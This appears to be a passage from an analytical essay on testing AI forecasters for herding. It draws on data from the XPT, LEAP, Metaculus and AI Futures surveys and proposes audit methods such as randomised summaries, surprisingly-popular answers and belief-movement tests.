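Most of the economists' tests for herding can't be applied to ESPAI, because each researcher usually answers only once and HLMI has no outcome yet. The tests require a consensus that the forecaster could have seen, plus either her later forecast of the same event or the event's outcome. Five other AI forecasting projects provide at least some of this data.

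Three of these panels are the XPT, LEAP and Metaculus. The fourth is a survey by the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The fifth is a group of researchers who answered the 2016 ESPAI and were surveyed again in 2019 (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

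| Project | What forecasters could see of others' forecasts | What the organisers recorded | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Nothing at first, then their team's, then other teams' | Forecasts at each stage, and guesses about what others would say | Effect of discussion; revisions; errors on short-run questions |
| LEAP | Published results of earlier rounds | Ranges and written reasons, with some questions repeated | Revisions; errors as questions resolve |
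| Metaculus | A running community forecast | Every forecast, though the public archive is incomplete | Revisions and errors, given individual forecasts |
| AI Futures survey | No published summary until the survey had closed | One set of forecasts per person | Accuracy; effect of news during the survey |
| 2019 re-contact survey | Published results of the 2016 survey | Two forecasts per person, three years apart | Changes of mind |

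Nobody seems to have published a full herding test on any of them. The nearest thing is a check on Metaculus data.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT comes closest to an experiment on influence because participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams, and later across teams, between June and October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of whom specialised in AI.

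At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, as Hadshar reports in a companion article. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Discussion had done little to close these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that a separate, more structured exchange between sceptics and people worried about AI narrowed a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

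If participants had tended to follow whomever they talked to, the two groups should have ended up closer together. That they didn't is good evidence against strong herding between the groups, but people may still have stayed close to their own group's views. Superforecasters' dates for "advanced AI", a system that passes a demanding Turing test and three other tests, became 38% less spread out during the tournament. The AI experts' dates became 35% more spread out, but only nine of them answered, so one person changing their mind could explain the increase.

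The superforecasters' convergence isn't necessarily herding either. About thirty of them gave dates. If their first dates had been equally good and their errors independent, each should have moved nearly all the way to the average after seeing the others, and the spread should have almost vanished, but it fell by only 38%. However, if they had all read the same reports beforehand, their colleagues' dates contained little new evidence, and even a small move may have been more than the evidence justified. Some of the fall may also come from people correcting careless first answers.

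### Did the XPT reward agreement?

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about extinction by 2100, so for years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters into two groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

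In that form, the method rewards only agreement, which is the extreme case of Morris and Shin's model. In the HLMI example, the forecaster's honest forecast is 2040 and the common information points to 2045. If she expects everyone else to be honest, she expects a median of mid-2042 and should report that. If the others reason the same way, she should report late 2043. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 2045, and in the limit her private signal has no influence.

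The 2021 paper acknowledges the problem. It gives the example of a forecaster who has read a relevant article in a language that few others know. She would have a reason to ignore the article, because the people she has to match haven't seen it. The paper proposes using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the real chance could be much higher, because people who read the same sources will miss the same articles.

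Reciprocal scoring can also reward forecasters for agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Suppose three people must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. Zero, 100 million and 500 million are all stable answers, because nobody gains by giving a different number from the other two people. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant known to work hard is enough to rule out the low-effort answers, provided that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number.

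In a randomised experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters paid for predicting each other were as accurate as forecasters paid for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than a group with neither incentive. This suggests that the method motivates effort. The result is a weaker reason to think the method gets forecasters to reveal private evidence, unless those in the experiment had much of it to hide.

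The XPT used a safer version of reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains that participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what experts and superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions, so the XPT didn't reward closeness to others' forecasts in the numbers it published as participants' own views. Someone who thought the risk was 20% could say so and predict that others would say 2% without lowering their reciprocal score.

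The other rewards didn't depend on agreement about extinction risk either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they went to people who made persuasive arguments or correctly predicted nearer events. Participants therefore earned almost nothing directly from their extinction forecasts, honest or not.

The separate predictions of what others would report would be valuable in a herding test because they record the consensus each person had in mind, which researchers usually have to guess. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how much risk others would report. If those people had herded, they would have moved towards a consensus higher than the real one, and a test using the actual median could have missed the herding.

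Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the median estimate of extinction risk was 3% overall but 0.24% for the top-scoring fifth, which was only five people. A high score may show only that someone knows the group's opinions, not that they are a better judge of AI risk. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than experts at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

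### When progress beats the consensus every time

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
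| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Individual errors must therefore have differed enough to partly cancel. That doesn't prove the participants had different evidence, because averaging also removes noise.

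Results like those in the table are a serious problem for the S statistic. If progress exceeds every forecast, the forecasts above the consensus never overshoot the outcome and those below it always fall short. The two frequencies are 0 and 1, so S, their average, is one half whether or not the forecasters herded.

Suppose the consensus for a benchmark score is 40%, with half the forecasters above it and half below. The table shows S for three groups and two possible outcomes.

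| Group | Lower forecasts | Higher forecasts | S if the score is 75% | S if the score is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 38% | 42% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 30% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exaggerating | 10% | 70% | 0.5 | 1 |

With a score of 75%, S does not distinguish between the groups. With a score of 45%, S differs for the honest group but suggests extreme anti-herding. S does not fall below one half for the herding group in either case.

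When the outcome is above the consensus, every forecast below the consensus falls short, so one of the two frequencies in S is 1 and S is at least one half. The same is true for any number of questions if progress beats the consensus on all of them. A researcher who used only such questions could find honesty or anti-herding, but not herding.

S can fall below one half only when some outcomes land above the consensus and others below it. Suppose nine of ten forecasters are above the consensus on one question, and the outcome is higher than all ten forecasts. On a second question, nine are below the consensus, and the outcome is lower than all ten. Across both questions, only one of the ten forecasts above the consensus overshoots the outcome, and only one of the ten below it falls short. S is therefore 0.1, as one would expect if forecasters moved away from the consensus in the right direction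 each time but not far enough.

The forecast-error regression has a similar weakness. If all forecasters face the same consensus, the slope on a single question is always −1, because raising a forecast by one point changes the error by one point. A useful test needs many questions and surprises in both directions.

The XPT also contains surprises in the other direction, but they concern climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Adding such questions would make the test work better, but it would require assuming that people herd as much about hydrogen as about AI.

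*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set of 111 that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Metaculus's proprietary aggregate, the "Metaculus prediction", was too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and the number of papers published. Across all the questions, it showed no sign of bias in either direction. Prieto scored only the aggregate, but a test for herding needs individual forecasts.

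### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

Forecasts in the AI Futures survey were also too high on some questions and too low on others. Epoch AI, a research group, published the outcomes. The last column gives the share of 80% ranges that contained the true value, counting only the minority of respondents who gave a valid range.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
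|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
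| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

For RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the outcome was so close to the median that there must have been many forecasts on each side of it. Revenue came closest to a one-sided miss, but more than half the ranges still included the outcome. This doesn't show how many people had a central forecast above $30.4 billion, because a range can include the outcome even when the central forecast is far too low.

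These outcomes would suit a herding test, but the forecasts don't, because the respondents had no published consensus to move towards. A researcher can't simply use the survey's own median instead. Half the forecasts on every question lie above that median and half below, so S is at least one half for each question and for any combination of questions.

Honest respondents would appear to anti-herd strongly. In the HLMI example, a forecaster who is above an average she has never seen probably received a private signal that was too high, so her forecast is more likely than not to be too high as well. For a very large group of honest forecasters who answer blind, S would be 0.75. Analysts could make the same mistake with any blind AI survey whose questions have resolved.

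The survey does provide a good example of shared news. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best score was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered in the weeks afterwards. An announcement that the later respondents had all heard is enough to explain this difference.

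Some influential forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra came third, according to Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Both were among the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to, so deference on AI timelines may be better justified than it was on Estimize, where influence was unrelated to accuracy. But the survey had only about ten questions, and AI Futures staff appear in the results only if they agreed to be named.

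Short-run accuracy is also a poor guide to who is right about distant dates. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Similarly, a herding test on one-year questions could fail to show whether people herd when they forecast HLMI.

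### Is there herding on Metaculus?

Metaculus users can see the community forecast before they enter their own, so the site lacks the main weakness of the AI Futures survey. They may also have had a reason to copy that forecast, since critics have said that the site's points system let lazy users collect points by staying close to the median.

Charles Dillon looked for signs of this in Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*. Dillon collected 626 resolved yes-or-no questions on all subjects, each lasting less than a year, and examined the first quarter of each question's life. If later forecasters copied the median, the middle half of the forecasts should have become narrower as more people joined. It hardly did:

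| Number of forecasters | Average width of the middle half of forecasts (percentage points) | Average move in the community forecast since the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 | |
| 4 | 22.2 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 7.4 |

Dillon concluded that there was little evidence of herding, or at least that herding did not increase with the number of forecasters. The second conclusion is safer, because the spread of the forecasts can stay steady as more people join even if a constant share of them copy the median. Suppose 40% of users always copy the median exactly and the rest report independent, normally distributed views. The middle half of the forecasts would be less than a third as wide as without copying, but after the first few forecasts, that width would stay about the same however many more people joined.

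The moves in the last column are more informative. If users drew their forecasts independently from the same distribution and no news arrived, each doubling of the group should reduce the typical move by about 30%. Starting from 11.6 points, the later moves would be about 8.2, 5.8 and 4.1. Copying would make them even smaller. The actual moves were larger, so later users kept changing the community forecast.

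That is moderate evidence against heavy copying, but news may have moved the forecasts, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes the median easier to move.

Dillon also found that the direction of one move didn't predict the direction of the next. If people had stayed too close to the old median, the community forecast should have kept moving in the same direction for several steps after each piece of news. But noise would have the opposite effect, because a median pushed up by a few odd forecasts tends to come back down, and the two effects could cancel out.

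None of this measures herding in the strict sense, because Dillon had no individual forecasts. It also doesn't cover long-range AI questions, where people who won't learn the answer for decades have less reason to trust their own research than people who expect to learn it within a year.

Anyone who obtained the individual forecasts would have to be careful with yes-or-no questions, because S makes honest forecasters look like herders. The outcome is always 0 or 1, which is more extreme than nearly every forecast. Suppose the community forecast is 50% on many questions, and honest, well-informed users say 60% on some and 40% on others. Their 60% forecasts are too high only when the event doesn't happen, which is 40% of the time. Their 40% forecasts are too low only when it does happen, which is also 40% of the time. S is therefore 0.4, even though nobody has herded.

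The forecast-error regression avoids this problem. A probability is a weighted average of the two possible outcomes, coded 0 and 1, so an honest forecaster's errors should average zero however far her forecast is from the community's. Noise would still produce a negative slope, as it does in economists' forecasts.

### What changed between two rounds of LEAP

LEAP is the best current source for the revision test, because its organisers have begun asking the same people the same questions again. Panellists usually give a middle estimate with a range around it and write down their reasons. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, so careless answers should be less common than in ESPAI. The Institute publishes the questions and forecasts online, so panellists can look up the panel's earlier forecasts.

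The experts disagree too much to all be repeating the same number. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. For example, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, of which people had solved one.

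The first outcomes suggest that LEAP will have the one-sided problem too. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that this was five of 15 problems, so the result is less precise than it looks.

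In spring 2026, the panel predicted the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed. Even within a single round, panellists who answered in those last days may have had information that the others lacked.

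For the question about AGI in the same round, panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen. The median expert said 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster said 80% and 2047.

A future vote settles the question, so panellists aren't rewarded for staying close to today's consensus, but they do have to forecast other people's opinions. Two panellists who expect the same technical progress can give different years because one thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists. The vote itself may also involve herding, since it is a yes-or-no judgment and panellists may hesitate to say yes until well-known colleagues have done so. A late date could then be an accurate forecast of a late vote, even if the technology arrived years earlier.

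Answers to questions about how other panellists will respond are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error involving a question of this type. Someone who predicts that 23% of panellists will describe AI progress as rapid may herself be certain that progress will be moderate, so her answer is not a 23% probability of rapid progress.

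The repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture). A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026.

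| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved, which looks like superforecasters following experts. LEAP's first results came out in November 2025, between the two rounds, so superforecasters could have seen the experts' forecasts before the second round.

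Copying can't be the whole explanation. If each group had moved towards the other, the experts' average would have fallen, but it rose. The superforecasters also ended slightly above the experts' 2025 average, which they wouldn't have done by only copying it. The superforecasters could have followed the experts' newer views, but then something else must have changed the experts' minds.

Shared news could explain both changes without any copying. Suppose that the AI developments of those nine months pointed to a level of about 8.24, and that everyone gave this evidence 53% of the weight and their old view 47%. The experts would move from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, exactly as they did. This match is weak evidence for the explanation, because the example uses two adjustable numbers to fit only two changes. But it shows that we should expect the gap to narrow when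 two groups respond sensibly to the same news. AI progress had also surprised superforecasters more in the XPT, so they had more to correct.

Chance alone could have halved the gap between the two groups. It probably doesn't explain why both groups rose, because careless answers mostly cancel in a group average. Between the two rounds, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If the changes were roughly normal, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. Superforecasters moved 0.19 levels more than the other group, which would be only about 1.7 standard errors even if the 264 people were split evenly between the groups, the split that gives the most precise comparison.

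Many panellists lowered their forecasts even though the averages rose, so noise could easily be mistaken for herding in a test of individual revisions. A third round would let the Institute check for this.

Shared news seems the best explanation for the rise. There is little evidence of copying, but a small amount would not show up in these averages. Of the experts who answered twice, 53% chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level in 2026, up from 38%. Experts who switched to it may have been drawn to the panel's favourite answer, or may just have moved up from the level below.

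### Why timelines have become shorter

Group averages can also hide changes of mind. In the 2019 re-contact survey, respondents who had also answered the 2016 ESPAI moved their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. The combined date for all 2019 respondents was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey. The group of repeat respondents was too small for their change to be statistically significant. If the change was real, the forecasts of people who joined in 2019 hid it in the overall result.

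Metaculus has the same difficulty on a larger scale because its users come and go. Its forecast dates for AGI have moved much earlier since the site began asking in 2020. Hadshar reports that the community's date in October 2022 was 2040 under a demanding definition. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave a median of about 2033, though this may not refer to exactly the same question. Some of the change could come from new users who joined after ChatGPT and already expected AGI soon.

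The passing of time should have pushed the date later. Suppose a forecaster in October 2022 gave AGI the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hadn't already arrived, and her median was 2040. By early 2026, with no AGI and no other news, her median would have moved to 2043. The shift that needs explaining is therefore closer to ten years than seven.

Noise is unlikely to have shifted the median of such a big group this far. Copying the median doesn't explain the shift well either, because people who stay close to a visible median keep it where it is. Herding on Metaculus should therefore have delayed the move to earlier dates. Once the median starts to fall, though, users who copy it make the fall look better supported than it is. Copying could also start the move if users follow someone outside the site, such as a prominent forecaster who announces an earlier date.

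Shared news is the simplest explanation, and some of that news came from mathematics between the two dates. At the end of 2024, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Anyone who follows AI will have heard about these results, and thousands of people could have moved their predicted dates earlier in the same week without seeing each other's forecasts.

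If the forecasters all moved their HLMI dates earlier because of FrontierMath results, their agreement would rest mostly on one body of evidence. Computers can check answers to FrontierMath problems automatically, but they can't do this for much of the work that HLMI has to cover. If success in mathematics turns out to be a poor guide to progress on that other work, all these forecasters will have moved their dates too far in the same direction.

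The timing of revisions could help distinguish forecasters who respond to news from those who copy others. Independent forecasters should respond to a major result soon after it appears, whether or not they have seen the community's new median. Copiers should respond only after the median or a well-known forecaster's estimate has changed, and by more if they check the site often. People who are slow to read the news would also respond late, so a researcher would need to know when each user last looked at the community forecast. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the AGI questions.

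## How to audit forecasts of distant dates and catastrophic risk

If a forecaster says in 2026 that HLMI will arrive in 2047, nobody can score her forecast for decades. A correct forecast that AI will cause human extinction could never be scored. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

An auditor can still find out how far experts move towards each other's forecasts, how many sources their views depend on, and whether they revise sensibly. These findings help show how much evidence is behind the forecast of 2047, but not whether it is a good forecast. Nobody seems to have published a full audit of this kind for AI experts, so the AI examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

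### Showing experts different summaries at random

Suppose an auditor asks 200 AI researchers for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving. Each gives a blind forecast, then sees a summary of other people's forecasts and may revise, as users did in the Estimize pilot in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*.

The simplest test would collect blind forecasts, show everyone the panel's median, say 2045, and let them revise, but the results would be hard to interpret. People who gave a careless first answer will tend to move back towards the middle even if they ignore the median. A control group that revises without seeing the median would show how much of the movement comes from such corrections. The group's average wouldn't reveal copying if the blind forecasts already averaged 2045, because it would stay at 2045 even if everyone adopted the median.

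It is better to show people different numbers, which must all be true. The auditor could show each researcher the middle one of five blind forecasts, picked at random from the rest of the panel. One researcher might see 2035 and another 2055, but both would have the same kind of information from the same kind of source. (Showing some people ESPAI's 2047 and others Metaculus's 2033 would be honest too, but people may trust one source more than the other.)

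Let B be a researcher's blind forecast, C the date she sees and R her revised forecast. The auditor estimates

R = a + bB + wC + error

Here w is the influence of C, the date shown. Because C is random, it is unrelated to what a researcher knows or how careless she was, so noise doesn't bias the estimate of w. If researchers who saw 2035 give a final forecast of 2042 on average, and those who saw 2055 give 2048, then w is 6/20, or 0.3.

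This experiment doesn't need many people. If the blind forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the revised forecasts vary by about 10 years for reasons unrelated to B and C, 200 researchers would give a 95% confidence interval extending about 0.13 on either side of the estimate of w.

But a forecaster can be influenced by others without herding. If the five other forecasters know as much as a researcher does and have separate evidence, she should give them about five sixths of the weight, so 0.3 would be far too little. If their dates differ from hers only through noise, she should give them no weight, and 0.3 would be too much. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposed comparing people's updates with a simple rule that multiplies a person's own odds by the odds someone else gives. That works if the other person started from even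 odds and has separate evidence. For extinction risk, it can give absurd results. Under this rule, someone who thinks the risk is 10% should lower their estimate to 1.2% after meeting another person who also says 10%.

A second random split comes closer to measuring herding in the strict sense. The auditor tells half the researchers that their revised forecasts will appear under their names, and promises the other half anonymity. Both halves see equally good evidence, so if w is 0.45 for named forecasts and 0.30 for anonymous ones, the extra 0.15 must come from concern about what others will think. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,200 researchers, or fewer if each answers several questions.

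### Asking for two answers and their sources

The experiment can't measure the influence of forecasts that experts read before the audit, so the auditor has to ask about those.

Clarke wants people who state a date to say how they arrived at it, and gives example answers. One person might say they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model without checking its assumptions. Another might say they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. An audit could ask each expert for their independent impression, their overall view after considering other people's opinions, and the sources that explain the difference, with a rough weight for each.

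Suppose 100 experts each give half the weight to the same published forecast of 2035 and half to their own work, which averages 2055. Their overall views average 2045. The published forecast has half the weight in that average, and each expert's own work has half of one percent. For sources of equal quality with independent errors, the effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

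1 / (0.5² + 100 × 0.005²) ≈ 4

So the 100 overall views carry about as much information as four independent sources. Averaging the 100 independent impressions with the published forecast, counted once, gives late 2054. Counting it once is an improvement only if the published forecast is no better than a typical expert's own work. If its author spent a year on the question and the experts spent ten minutes each, it deserves more weight than one expert's impression.

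People may also misreport their sources without meaning to. Another commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason may think she has weighed the reason when she has only trusted the speaker. The reasons she hears are also a biased selection, since people tend to repeat the arguments for their own view.

Chains of deference are another difficulty. A third commenter recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach some milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and some of those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. A survey that asked only for immediate sources would have found many names, when much of the evidence came from one. (Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so the people who deferred to him did well.)

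The auditor can partly check these answers against the experiment. If experts say they give no weight to other people's dates but have a w of 0.3 in the experiment, their reports about older influences are probably unreliable too.

The auditor could ask experts, "If METR's time horizons turned out to be four times too long, what would your date be?" If 70 of 100 experts would move their dates later by five years or more, an error in that one series would affect most of the panel, even if no one had copied anyone else. Experts may not predict their own reactions well, but this question doesn't require them to remember what persuaded them.

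### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

Even when experts form their impressions independently, combining those impressions gives too much weight to shared evidence, because every expert counts it. Two related methods try to correct for this by asking people what they expect others to say.

For questions with a few fixed answers, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be outvoted. The actual vote for yes was therefore lower than the average prediction, which made the correct answer, "no", the surprisingly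 popular one.

To see why this works, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would if it were yes. People know these two figures but not the true answer, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the true answer is no, only 60% say yes, which is lower than they predicted.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art results are the most relevant to AI risk. When a work was worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was in a high price range, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that fact once for every voter. AI experts all know that predictions of catastrophe have usually been wrong, so a vote on whether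 AI poses a serious danger could overcount that record in the same way.

An auditor could ask, "Given current evidence, is HLMI more likely than not to arrive by 2050?" If 40% of respondents say yes but on average they predicted that only 30% would, the surprisingly popular answer is yes. The words "given current evidence" follow a suggestion by Prelec and colleagues, because the method can find only the answer that the group's evidence supports, and that evidence may be misleading.

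The method also depends on people knowing what their colleagues believe, and AI researchers sometimes don't. In the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, the belief that larger systems would solve practical problems was less popular than respondents predicted, so the method would have rejected it. But respondents may have overestimated its popularity only because the people who held it were outspoken.

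Someone who wants a particular answer to win could also cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring system meant to discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions. The system also scores each answer by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. An answer that 20% of people give when the group predicted 10% scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that 60% give when the group predicted 75% scores −0.22. In theory, honest answers maximise a person's expected score even if she believes she is in the minority. That makes the system safer for an audit than the original form of reciprocal scoring, which rewards experts for matching each other's forecasts.

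The other method works for dates and probabilities. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) asks each person for her own estimate and for the average she expects from everyone else. Let f be the average of the first answers and g the average of the second.

Suppose that in the HLMI example the shared information points to 2045 and the private signals average 2035. Honest forecasts then average 2040, but the forecasters, as in Morris and Shin's model, expect each other's dates to average mid-2042. The actual average is two and a half years earlier than they predicted, which shows that the private evidence points to an earlier date than the shared information does. The correction therefore moves the average even earlier.

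How far to move it depends on how much weight private evidence has in the average forecast. If that weight is v, the right estimate for a large group is

f + (f − g) / v

The auditor doesn't know v. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, sets v to 1 and gives 2f − g. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends 3f − 2g. Rilling proves that, in this model with a large group, 3f − 2g is the largest correction of this type that has no bigger expected squared error than the plain average for any value of v.

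| Weight of private evidence (v) | Average forecast (f) | Average prediction of others (g) | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2042.5 | 2044.4 | 2040.6 | 2038.8 | 2035 |
| 0.50 | 2040.0 | 2042.5 | 2037.5 | 2035.0 | 2035 |
| 0.80 | 2037.0 | 2038.6 | 2035.4 | 2033.8 | 2035 |

One could estimate v from the answers. In the model, a forecaster whose own date is one year later should expect the others' average to be v years later, so v is the slope of a line fitted to the predicted averages against the forecasters' own dates. But careless answers flatten that line. If they cut the estimate of v from 0.5 to 0.25, the correction in the middle row doubles from five years to ten, giving 2030. The fixed formulas are safer. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, instead use the predictions to weight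 each person differently, which allows for differences in skill but is harder to estimate.

Rilling tested the neutral pivot on twelve datasets, and it beat the plain average in all of them. It reduced typical error most for guesses about biased coins (30%) and least for the two sets of basketball forecasts (3% and under 1%). The basketball forecasts were the only predictions of real future events, so the gains for AI forecasts could be small.

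The correction also assumes that errors in private evidence cancel out in a large group. If all the experts get their private evidence from using the same few AI models at work, f − g can move the average towards a shared mistake. The correction is also too small if experts adjust their dates to agree with each other. If they give accuracy and agreement equal weight, the neutral pivot in the HLMI example gives 2038.3 instead of 2035.

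The method is even less reliable for extinction risk. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot was less effective when the true probability was close to 0 or 1. Suppose experts put the risk of extinction at 3% on average and expect others to say 5%. The minimal pivot gives 1%, and the neutral pivot gives −1%, which Rilling's procedure would round up to zero. That zero would not show that extinction is impossible. For small risks, the gap between f and g is useful as a sign of how experts see their colleagues, but not for correcting their forecasts.

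### Checking whether experts change their minds too much

If a panel answers the same questions repeatedly, the auditor can run the revision test described earlier. That test relies on the principle that a rational person can't predict her own changes of mind. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses the same principle to test whether people's probabilities move too much or too little.

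Let p be a forecaster's probability that HLMI will arrive by 2040. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single change from p to q, the difference between the two is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

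Because she can't predict whether q will be above or below p, the right-hand side averages zero.

A forecaster who says 30%, 50%, 30%, 50% and 30% in successive surveys has a movement of 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but is as uncertain at the end as at the start. If forecasters often do this, they are changing their minds without learning anything. Someone who goes from 30% to 20% to 10% has a movement of only 0.02, although her uncertainty has fallen by 0.12. If that is typical, forecasters are revising too little to justify how certain they become.

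Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Random reporting errors would have had to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

No outcome is necessary, which makes the test attractive for HLMI, but it has several weaknesses there:

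- It works on probabilities and fails on median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational person. The auditor therefore has to ask for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year.
- It can't detect anything when a forecaster starts from 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Asking about several years avoids this.
- All the forecasters live through the same history. Each quarter without HLMI should lower the probability that it arrives by 2040 a little, so honest forecasters may drift from 30% to 10% and appear to move too little. The equation balances only if one also counts the histories in which HLMI arrives and their probabilities leap to 100%. A panel needs many different questions to average over such histories.
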